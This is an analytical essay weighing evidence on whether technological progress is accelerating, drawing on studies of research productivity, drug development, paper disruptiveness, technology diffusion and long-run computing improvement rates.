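Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is the eighteen-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law. Since transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate, research productivity halved roughly every ten years. They also found that productivity declined in crop and medical research. A later study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, which Nintil mentions, applied the method to Germany and China and found the same trend.

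Research productivity across the American economy has halved about every 13 years, falling by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the decline of scientific institutions, cites the 41-fold fall as evidence of a slowdown. But most of that fall reflects growth in the number of researchers rather than slower progress. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay critical of Bloom and colleagues, notes that the number of researchers rose 23-fold over the same period. Even if growth had stayed constant, research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 23. Productivity growth itself declined by the remaining factor of about 1.8 (41 divided by 23).

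### Drugs per billion dollars

In medicine, the decline long seemed even more regular. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, counted the new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars companies spent on research. After adjusting for inflation, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around eighty-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

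One explanation that Scannell and colleagues gave is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with old ones that still work and cost almost nothing, just as a new pop song would have trouble selling if everyone could get the Beatles' records free and never tired of them. They also blamed stricter regulation, a tendency to spend money without much thought, and too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules. They didn't think that chemists had simply run out of good molecules. The Beatles problem resembles Gordon's argument, since a good cheap treatment for high blood pressure reduces the value of finding another. The other three are problems that people could fix.

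Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, reported that the efficiency of drug development stopped falling around 2010 and had improved somewhat by 2018. They attributed much of the improvement to better information about which biological targets cause disease. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 novel drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, but companies also spent more, so efficiency rose much less than the number of approvals. About half of the drugs approved in 2024 were for rare diseases, and a simple count gives each of these the same weight as a widely used drug such as penicillin.

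A sixty-year decline in research productivity can therefore end without much warning. On the other hand, a modest recovery hardly dents an eighty-fold fall.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Bloom and colleagues treat constant percentage growth as normal, so they count a research workforce as less productive if it has to expand to maintain that growth. In a *Should-Read* post for Equitable Growth, an economist asked why that should be the benchmark. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* makes the same objection by comparing the economy to a vehicle, with speed representing output and fuel representing research. If each litre of fuel adds 10 miles per hour, a litre raises the vehicle's speed by 50% when it is travelling at 20 miles per hour but by 10% when it is travelling at 100, although the engine works just as well at both speeds.

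Technology may behave like this. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compared an exponential model of total factor productivity with a linear one, in which it rises by the same amount each year. The linear model fit better across countries and periods and gave useful long-term forecasts. In a 2023 version, Philippon reported no sign that the yearly gains get larger as productivity rises, which is what exponential growth requires. A follow-up by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the linear model in the United States, even when the statistical test started with a low prior probability that it was correct. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.)

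Gordon's figures show roughly how much this matters. If American output per hour was 100 in 1920, his growth rates imply about 400 in 1970, 750 in 2006 and 825 in 2016. The average gain was 6 points a year before 1970, almost 10 points between 1970 and 2006, and 7 or 8 points after that. Yearly gains rose during the first period, and by 1970 growth of 2.82% added about 11 points a year. Measured in points, the slowdown of the 1970s was therefore small, but the one after 2006 was clear. Output per hour also depends on capital and education, so this is only a loose check on Philippon's claim.

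The linear model supports the acceleration thesis even less than Gordon's account does. Under it, growth in a typical decade doesn't accelerate even in the weak sense that yearly gains get larger, as they do with compound interest. Yet Philippon also found that the size of the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three increases in three centuries look more like acceleration in steps than like Gordon's single wave, but the model doesn't predict when or whether another will come.

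Whether constant gains count as slowing progress depends on whether we care about amounts or percentages. The same *Should-Read* post accepts that an innovation adds less to people's well-being when they are already rich. If an extra thousand dollars a year matters less to someone earning $50,000 than to someone earning $5,000, constant dollar gains mean slowing progress in the sense that matters to most people.

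Additive growth also leaves much of Bloom's puzzle unexplained. The blogger himaginary (2022), in *Additive Growth*, quotes Philippon's warning that his model "does not necessarily solve" it. A 23-fold increase in researchers ought to have made the yearly gains much larger, but they have stayed about the same size since 1930.

### Are discoveries less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, looked for a slowdown in the research itself. They used the CD index, which scores a paper from −1 to 1 by how later authors cite it. Suppose a new paper builds on ten older ones. If later authors cite the new paper but not the ten, it has apparently replaced them, and its score moves towards 1. If they cite the new paper together with the older ones, it has consolidated existing work, and its score moves towards −1. Later papers that cite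 only the older work pull the score towards zero.

The average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90% across 45 million papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% across 3.9 million patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same. As in Huebner's calculation, much of the decline comes from a larger denominator, because researchers now publish far more papers that aren't disruptive.

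Critics have since traced much of the decline to the data. Holst and colleagues (2024) noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, since nobody can cite it together with references that aren't in the database. Many old papers get this score only because their references are missing from the database. As record-keeping improved, these false scores became rarer and the average fell. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Macher and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in patents. The data left out citations to pre-1976 patents, so patents from the late 1970s seemed to build less on earlier work than they did. Petersen and colleagues (2024) objected to the index itself, because reference lists have grown longer, and longer lists lower the score even if science hasn't changed.

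Park, Leahey and Funk answered the first objection in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They argued that the decline remains statistically significant after excluding papers without references, and that their critics' own regression shows this. They also listed other studies with the same result. Lin and colleagues found the decline in 20 million papers and 4 million patents, and attributed part of it to the rise of remote collaboration. Leahey and colleagues found it among 2,500 highly cited papers from 1931 to 1987. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) collects more of this literature, going back to Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 study of 2.9 million patents.

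The supporting studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many use the CD index or a similar measure, so their results can't be used to rebut an objection to the index, and Funk or Leahey worked on several of them. In a sample of millions of papers, even a small decline can be statistically significant. Disruptiveness seems to have fallen, but probably by much less than 90%.

*Below the Surface* gives reasons to expect some decline. Small teams tend to produce disruptive work, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas, and teams have been growing. In very large fields, it is also hard for new ideas to get attention. These are problems with how people organise research, and they could slow science even if many easy discoveries remained.

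### Ideas, or growth?

If research has become less productive, ideas may be harder to find or harder to turn into economic growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate these explanations using 45 years of patent data covering all American firms. Patents per unit of research spending have been rising. A given percentage increase in a firm's research leads to at least as large an increase in its patents as it used to. Output per worker also grows faster at firms whose patents grow faster, and that relationship has been fairly steady.

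The decline has been in the growth that patents don't explain. A firm with the same growth in patents now tends to grow more slowly than a similar firm did in the 1980s. If that is right, the cause of the slowdown lies largely outside the research laboratory. One possible cause is the decline of young firms, which often bring new methods into use. In Gordon's own account of the American economy, their share of employment fell from 19.2% in 1982 to 10.7% in 2011.

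The weak point is the use of patents to measure ideas. Firms may now split one invention across several patents, or patent things they once wouldn't have. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this by reporting little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and growth has also held steady, which it shouldn't have if patents had become worthless. But the data start around 1980, after Gordon's great inventions had spread, so they can't show whether ideas were easier to find in 1930.

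Gordon also noticed that patents were rising while productivity slowed. He took this to mean that the digital revolution had matured and that each new invention now did less for productivity. Fort and colleagues find that a patent's contribution has held up, which counts against his explanation but not against the slowdown itself. The wider dispute is partly about definitions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five ways to measure research productivity and observes that they don't move together.

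### How fast research has to grow

Even if Bloom and colleagues are right and research productivity keeps falling, progress can stay steady, as it did for transistors, when the number of researchers grows as fast as their productivity falls. Progress can speed up if their number grows faster than that.

A simplified version of Jones's equation from the discussion of feedback shows what this takes. Let g be the growth rate of technology, n the growth rate of research effort, and β the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress at a given level of technology, then g rises whenever n is greater than βg and falls whenever n is smaller. It settles where the two are equal, at

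g = n/β.

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* gives β as about 3 for the whole American economy. A 23-fold increase in researchers over seventy years is growth of about 4.5% a year, which would support long-run productivity growth of 1.5%. For productivity to grow by 3% a year, research effort would need to grow by 9% a year, doubling in less than eight years. Even this would raise the growth rate only once, and productivity would then grow exponentially at the new constant rate. The growth rate of productivity can keep rising only if the growth rate of research effort keeps rising too.

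The number of human researchers can't outgrow the population forever. If it stopped growing tomorrow, productivity growth of 1.5% would halve within about 22 years. This is the best argument for expecting a slowdown, and it holds even if research gets no less efficient than it is now.

Machines could replace the missing researchers, but how much this helps depends heavily on β. If β is 3, the economy-wide figure, a one-time tenfold increase in research effort would make technology grow ten times as fast at first. The effect would then fade, leaving technology only about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of ten). Machine researchers also wouldn't start an explosion if their number merely rose in proportion to technology, since that requires β to be below 1 in this version of the equation. For transistors, however, an 18-fold increase in effort went with about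 21 doublings, which puts β near 0.2. The two figures are so far apart that a single estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find is of little use for predicting progress in either chips or the whole economy.

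## The case that some technologies advance while others stall or fail

Chips and the whole economy give such different figures partly because "technology" covers thousands of things that improve at different speeds. Critics who stress this unevenness may be making any of three claims:

- Progress is uneven, so some technologies improve quickly while others stall or fail.
- The average rate of improvement across all technologies is not rising.
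- The fastest technology does not pull the others along.

An accelerationist can accept that progress is uneven. Kurzweil's 2024 version of his law covers only information technologies, so slow progress in aeroplanes doesn't contradict it. The other two claims are a bigger problem for his argument, because he expects computing to transform medicine, manufacturing and the rest of life.

### Edgerton on invention and use

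The British historian David Edgerton argued in *Ever accelerating hype* (1997) that people have long claimed that change is accelerating. In the nineteenth century people already complained that science was advancing faster than society could cope with, and by the early twentieth century academics called the problem "cultural lag". In 1948 an analyst counted three industrial revolutions and predicted a "staggering" fourth, based on atomic energy and supersonic flight.

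Edgerton granted that an old idea could still be true, so he looked for evidence. The world economy grew considerably more slowly between 1973 and 1992 than between 1950 and 1973. How people lived and worked also changed rapidly in the earlier period. Italy lost 2.8 million farming jobs in the twelve years after 1954, and the six founding members of the Common Market cut coal from 75% of their energy to 31% in seventeen years. Edgerton concluded only that nobody had proved the case for acceleration. He published this in April 1997, early in the American productivity revival of 1996 to 2004.

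*The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008), first published in 2006, explains why the impression of acceleration persists. Most histories date a technology by its invention, but its use typically peaks many decades later. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. Histories of invention also leave out most inventions, because most fail.

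One of Edgerton's examples is NASA's X-43A, an unmanned aircraft that flew at about Mach 7 (seven times the speed of sound) for ten seconds in March 2004. Pilots had flown the X-15 rocket plane at Mach 6.7 in the 1960s, and the bomber that carried the X-43A into the air had also carried X-15s, yet a newspaper called the 2004 flight the result of "a century's steady advance". Edgerton doesn't mention that another X-43A reached about Mach 9.6 that November, but even that is a modest gain over the X-15 after almost four decades.

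Edgerton also wants historians to compare each technology with the best alternative. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways by asking how the country would have managed with canals and wagons instead. He calculated that railways raised output in 1890 by less than 5%, so without them the economy would have reached the same level a year or two later.

Comparing an invention with its alternatives is a good way to test its importance, but it can mislead if we apply it to technology as a whole. Canals, wagons and railways each look dispensable because the others exist, but an economy without any of them would lose far more than the sum of their separate contributions. We also can't infer how fast new technologies are arriving from heavy use of old ones. Edgerton's evidence mainly weakens arguments that infer acceleration from a list of inventions. A London Review of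 Books review of *The Shock of the Old* noted that he wasn't attacking innovation as such.

### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that earlier generations saw more change than his own. His grandmother was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. Electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics arrived during her lifetime, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to the information age and the contraceptive pill. He had also watched men walk on the Moon, but "with little to come of it".

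*You Call this Progress?*, a post on the blog Do the Math, makes a similar comparison for medicine. Before the post's author was born, researchers had produced vaccines against smallpox, diphtheria, tetanus, polio, measles and several other diseases. By the time of the post, they had far more money and had added vaccines against chickenpox, hepatitis A and B, meningitis, rotavirus and a few other diseases.

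Readers of Nordmann's article replied with long lists of their own, including medical scanners, satellite navigation, cheap air travel and the web. Comparing lists cannot settle the matter, for the same reason that nobody could agree on milestones. The two lifetimes are also unequal, since his grandmother lived about eighty years and Nordmann was about 52 when he wrote.

Nordmann's statistic is more useful than his list, but it doesn't clearly support him. In West Germany, about 34 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year in 1960. In Germany today about three do, a fall of roughly 90%. That is at least as large a percentage fall as in his grandmother's day, though the earlier fall saved far more lives per thousand births. Nordmann was also wrong to say that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated". In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke fell by about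 three quarters between 1969 and 2013.

### Smil's comparison with microchips

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who studies energy and technology, compared measured rates of progress. In *Moore's Curse*, a column for IEEE Spectrum, he argued that microchips had given people unrealistic expectations of other technologies. The table below lists his yearly rates. The last column shows how long each quantity takes to double at that rate, or to halve in the case of steel.

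| Measure | Period | Yearly change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Light per watt, outdoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Fuel efficiency of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
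| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 13 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | since 1958 | about 0% | none |

Smil gave a rate of 46% a year for microchips, which corresponds to doubling every 18 months with continuous compounding. His later column, *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (Smil, 2022), implies a slightly slower rate. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and half a century later the largest Apple chip had over 50 billion. That is about 24 doublings, or 40% a year, which is still more than ten times most of the rates in the table.

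Some of the contrast comes from comparing efficiency, which has a ceiling, with transistor counts, which have no nearby one. Efficiency rose by 1.8% a year, or about sixfold in a century, between the steam generators of 1900 and the combined gas and steam plants of 2000. The best such plants now turn around 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so their efficiency can't even double. Smil's second column also shows that chips aren't unique, because the explosive power of weapons grew even faster.

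But the slow technologies supply food, energy, materials and transport, which people can't do without. Smil concluded that these technologies mostly improve by 1.5 to 3% a year. He chose his examples himself, and much larger datasets of improvement rates now exist, but nothing in his table looks like superexponential growth. According to a review in American Affairs, Smil and others who share his outlook think that the singularity has already happened, as a one-time burst of innovation in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and that slower innovation is the historical norm.

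### Airliners: faster until 1958

In the late 1930s, the Douglas DC-3 carried passengers at about 300 kilometres per hour. The last large propeller airliners flew at about 550, and the Boeing 707 jet reached 885 in 1958. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the 707. If passenger speeds had kept growing by the same percentage each year as they did between the ocean liners of 1900 and the 707, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 39,000 kilometres per hour, roughly the record Apollo 10's crew set returning from the Moon.

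The Anglo-French Concorde broke the pattern for a while. It entered service in 1976 and flew at about twice the speed of sound. Novak (2026) writes in *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* that it took three hours to fly from London to New York. It stopped flying in 2003 without a successor.

Supersonic flight is physically possible but difficult. An aircraft flying faster than sound burns a lot of fuel and creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of these booms in 1964. Military jets produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and the response was hostile. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft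 from flying faster than sound over land.

The ban removed many of the best routes, but Concorde also had commercial problems. Most passengers preferred a cheaper seat to a faster one. Edgerton reports that airlines said they couldn't make a profit with Concorde even if they got it for nothing, which British Airways and Air France effectively did.

Development has now restarted. NASA built the X-59, a research aircraft whose long nose is meant to reduce the sonic boom to a thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, as Hatfield (2026) reported in *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*. By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). In June the FAA proposed to replace its speed limit with a noise limit, and hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027.

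The American company Boom Supersonic plans an airliner called Overture, which would be slower than Concorde, which entered service in 1976. *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a speed of Mach 1.7, 60 to 80 seats, and 130 orders and pre-orders. The company was aiming for 2029, but in October 2026 Scott Kirby, the head of its customer United Airlines, said Overture would take longer, as EconoTimes reported in *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*.

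### The Moon, and cheaper rockets

Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. The rockets worked, but the landings stopped for political reasons. The United States had wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and after it won, few politicians wanted to keep paying. NASA's share of federal spending had peaked at over 4% in 1966 and was below 1% by 1975.

Crewed flight continued in low orbit, and the International Space Station has had people on board since November 2000. Returning to the Moon has taken much longer than getting there did. Apollo 8 took three astronauts into lunar orbit in 1968, seven years after the first human spaceflight. In 2019 the American government set 2024 as the date for the next landing, and missed it. The first mission of NASA's Artemis programme flew around the Moon without a crew in November 2022. NASA designed the second to take four astronauts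 around the Moon without landing.

Launch costs fell sharply after a long stall. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, estimated in 2018 that launch to low orbit had cost about $18,500 per kilogram on average from 1970 to 2000, with little improvement. The Space Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram. SpaceX later advertised a price of $2,720 per kilogram for its Falcon 9 rocket, whose first stage can land and fly again. The comparison is loose because the Shuttle figure is a government's cost and the Falcon 9 figure is a company's price for a full load. But the Shuttle figure is about twenty times the Falcon 9 figure, and the drop came after three decades in which an observer could reasonably have concluded that rockets had matured.

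Cheaper launches haven't yet restored Apollo's ability to land people on the Moon. SpaceX has used most of its flights to launch its own internet satellites, which serve millions of paying customers. A single growth rate for "spaceflight" would hide both the quick fall in launch prices and the half-century lapse in the ability to reach the Moon.

### Nuclear power: slower and dearer to build

Edgerton describes Britain as the world's leading producer of nuclear power for the decade after 1956. In 1965 it chose a new design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor. Construction began in the 1960s, but the first wasn't complete until 1976 and the last until 1989. Edgerton cites a prediction that Britain would lose about £2 billion, in 1975 prices, compared with building a rival design. When the government privatised the electricity industry, it effectively gave these reactors away.

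Later nuclear projects in rich countries also ran late and over budget. France began building the Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, planning to finish in about five years for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, by which time its cost had risen to about €13 billion. In the US state of Georgia, two reactors at the Vogtle plant opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

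Rising costs stopped the expansion of nuclear power. The causes included stricter safety rules after accidents, design changes during construction, and interest payments during delays. In some countries, cheap gas was also a substitute. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly and its costs fell, so physics can't explain the rise in costs elsewhere. China, which has more reactors under construction than any other country, often finishes one in five to seven years.

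Nuclear power has restarted in some places but has not regained its earlier importance. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and was about 9% in 2024, although total output was close to a record. We expect most technologies to get cheaper as people gain experience building them, but in France and the United States, reactors became more expensive.

### A failure, a comeback and a late arrival

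BookWyrm's summary of Smil's book *Invention and Innovation* lists airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight among the inventions that failed to dominate as promised. In 1929 the *Graf Zeppelin* flew around the world, and the developers of the Empire State Building announced that airships would moor at its top, though none ever did in regular service. The *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people, and two years later Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane. Helium would have solved the danger of hydrogen, but airships flew at only about 125 kilometres per hour, and engineers had no way to make something that large go much faster. Aeroplanes were better and replaced them, and passenger airships have returned only for sightseeing.

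Electric cars seemed to have failed in the same way. In the early twentieth century, Edgerton notes, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than either steam or electric ones. About a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918 were electric. Petrol won, partly because drivers couldn't recharge away from the electricity network and batteries needed constant care. A person writing in 1990 would probably have listed electric cars among the failures, but better batteries have since revived them, and in 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric.

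In 2002, people with brain–computer links could send two bits a minute. In 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters, and enthusiasts projected that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann found this forecast absurd and called it "fantastic", because users had to concentrate so hard to send each bit.

The forecast missed its date, but both simple extrapolations also failed. Users would have reached almost 180,000 letters a minute in 2020 if the 20-fold gain had repeated every four years, but only about 22 if they had gained the same number of bits each year. In 2021 researchers reported that a paralysed man with an implant could write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2023 another implant decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Nordmann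 was right that the trend couldn't continue, but progress was much faster than his objection suggested.

### Do new technologies spread faster?

Accelerationists could concede all these failures and still argue that successful inventions now reach people sooner. A popular chart supports this claim. By its figures, the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users, radio 38, television 13 and the internet four.

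The chart includes only successful technologies, and its comparisons between them are flawed. Fifty million people were about 3% of the world's population in 1900 and are about 0.6% today, so later products have to reach a smaller share of people. The starting dates are also inconsistent. The four-year figure for the internet counts from the early 1990s, when the web opened to the public. Edgerton notes that timelines often date the internet to 1965, and from that year it took about three decades, almost as long as radio. Telephone companies also had to string wires to every home, whereas most early internet users already had a telephone line.

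*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) is a more careful study, covering 25 technologies in up to 139 countries. Comin and Mestieri estimated each technology's "adoption lag", the time from its invention to its arrival in a country, and separately estimated how intensively people went on to use it. They inferred the lag from the shape of the technology's growth curve in each country, because the curve bends more sharply when a technology is new there than when it is established.

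The average lag was 42 years, but it differed greatly between technologies.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 29 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened, and poor countries have partly caught up. On the fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the figures are 11 and 14 years.

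The lags also depend on which invention dates we use. If we date the internet to 1965, its lag becomes 24 years, longer than that of mobile phones. The data may also omit countries that were very slow to adopt a recent technology, which would make recent lags look shorter. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse a trend across two centuries.

But lags fell gradually, by a factor of about two per century in Western countries and about three elsewhere. On Kurzweil's assumption, the rate of progress rises about a thousandfold per century. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a lag measures how soon an invention arrives, not how often new ones appear. Still, Kurzweil used the spread of mobile phones and the web as examples of what he was measuring, and the best data on their spread don't show a rate close to his.

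A technology can reach a country without being widely used there. After allowing for income, Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones did. For a technology from 1983, their trend implies about 24%. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but the gap in use has widened. AI has spread faster than any of the 25 technologies they studied, at least by number of users, but it needed only devices that people already owned.

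### Can information technology replace the rest?

An accelerationist can reasonably reply to the story of Concorde that slower aeroplanes matter less than they seem to, because people who flew to New York for a meeting can now hold it by video. On this view, a stalled technology is not a problem if information technology takes over its function.

This has clearly happened to letters. The American postal service carried almost 104 billion pieces of first-class mail in 2001 and about 46 billion in 2023. It has also happened to some commuting. Americans worked from home on about 7% of their paid working days in 2019 and more than a quarter in 2023.

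Air travel as a whole grew even as calls became much cheaper, which suggests that calls did not mainly replace journeys. The real cost of a telephone call fell by about 99% over the twentieth century, as Edgerton notes, and video calls later became almost free. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, a rise of more than fourteenfold while the world's population roughly doubled. Edgerton pointed out in 1997 that people were using both telephones and aeroplanes more.

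These totals are consistent with calls replacing some journeys. Incomes rose and fares fell, so people might have flown even more without telephones. Calls can also create journeys, because people with friends or customers abroad have a reason to visit them. But the net effect was too small to make transport unimportant.

Information technology seems able to replace travel and transport only when their purpose is to convey information. It can replace a letter and much of a business meeting, but it can only help to organise a holiday, a hospital visit or a shipment of steel. It can therefore do some of what Concorde did but very little of what nuclear power does, since an office that holds its meetings by video still needs electricity.

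### Unevenness and the average

Whether the average rate of improvement is rising depends heavily on how we calculate it. Suppose computing makes up 1% of an economy and improves at a constant 40% a year, while everything else improves at a constant 2%.

| Weight given to computing | Average growth at the start | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its quantity, at the starting prices | 2.4% | 22% | 40% |
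| A constant 1% of spending | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| A share of spending that halves every ten years | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

In the first row, the average accelerates sharply even though no technology does. When quantities grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their total rises towards that of the fastest. Unevenness can therefore produce the pattern that accelerationists look for. In the last row, the same technologies produce a slowdown, because computers become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their money on them.

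The first method implies that a phone with a million times the computing power of an old mainframe is worth a million mainframes to its owner, which is hard to believe. Official output statistics are closer to the second method, because statisticians keep updating the weights to match what people spend. Under that method, fast progress in chips raises the average permanently only if spending moves towards chips and the things they improve. Gordon's productivity figures showed little sign of such a rise up to 2016, apart from the temporary revival after 1996.

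So accelerationists can't refute Smil by citing chips, but his examples of corn and steel don't show that the average is flat either. One reader who criticized Nordmann wrote that a history of acceleration was only "supporting evidence, not a necessary condition", because what matters is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI. This is the feedback argument again, and it requires the fastest technology to speed up others in future, even if it hasn't done so before.

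### Does the fastest technology pull the rest?

Chips have greatly helped some other technologies. Smil himself credits them with revolutions in lighting and solar power, because LEDs and solar cells are also semiconductors. Their makers can borrow methods from chipmakers, but farmers and steelworkers can borrow much less. Aircraft designers have used computers intensively since the 1960s and have made airliners safer and more economical, but not faster.

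Demand for computing and communication has also brought new money to supersonic flight, spaceflight and nuclear power, all of which had stalled. Boom is financing its airliner, Overture, by selling gas turbines to AI data centres. The turbines share a core with Overture's engines, and Aerospace America reports $1.2 billion in orders. Blake Scholl, who runs Boom, says that these sales "pay for the development of the supersonic jet". Customers for satellite internet have paid for many of SpaceX's launches, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could reopen it.

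However, money and tools help with only some of the steps in developing a technology. Nordmann's example was the "lab on a chip", which can take many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected it to transform diagnosis at the pace of Moore's law. Nordmann answered that doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and that researchers in pathology and physiology would first have to work out what the new ones meant, which would be slower.

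## Measured improvement rates in computing and other technologies

A technology can improve quickly for decades without its rate of improvement rising. The acceleration thesis requires a rising rate, while Smil's comparison with microchips shows only that rates differ between technologies, so both could be correct. Economists and engineers have compiled longer and broader records than Smil's. The best of these records cover computing, which is also the strongest case for acceleration.

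### Computing from pencil and paper to 2006

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) rates the performance of 253 calculating devices and estimates what each cost to buy and run. The devices include the abacus, which Becker complained that Kurzweil had left out. On the paper's scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 scores one. By 2006, a dollar bought about seven trillion times as much computing as in 1850.

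Nearly all of that gain came after the Second World War. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table shows his logarithmic rates converted to ordinary yearly percentages. The last column gives the doubling time that Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies for the middle of each period.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time by Kurzweil's formula |
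|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | about 3 years (1900–1945) |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil's doubling times shrink smoothly, while Nordhaus's lengthened for forty years after the growth rate jumped in the 1940s, then fell sharply in the mid-1980s. Only those two increases in the growth rate are statistically clear, so Nordhaus's record looks more like two separate jumps than a continuous rise. He left the slow growth of the 1970s as an open question.

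Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the early machines. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar grew about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In Nordhaus's data, the median cost of a calculation fell less than sixfold from the late nineteenth century to the 1940s. Part of the difference arises because Kurzweil plotted famous machines, while Nordhaus took the median of each period. Nordhaus also warns of large errors before 1945, but estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the gap. He reports that in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five.

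Acceleration seemed plausible in the late 1990s. The computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that progress in computing "seems to be accelerating", and Kurzweil published his formula two years later. Both wrote after the fastest growth in Nordhaus's record.

### Which curve fits?

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who studied technological change at MIT, tried to measure what a technology does instead of following one device. Their measures for information technology cover storing, transmitting and processing information, so a single storage series can run from punch cards through magnetic tape to optical disks. They assumed that each measure grew exponentially.

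Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on six of these series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the records, so a machine counted only if it beat every earlier one. They then fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, it is a hyperbola, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero.

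λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. This is the best evidence that the growth rate of information technology has risen over the long run, and it covers storage and communication as well as computing speed.

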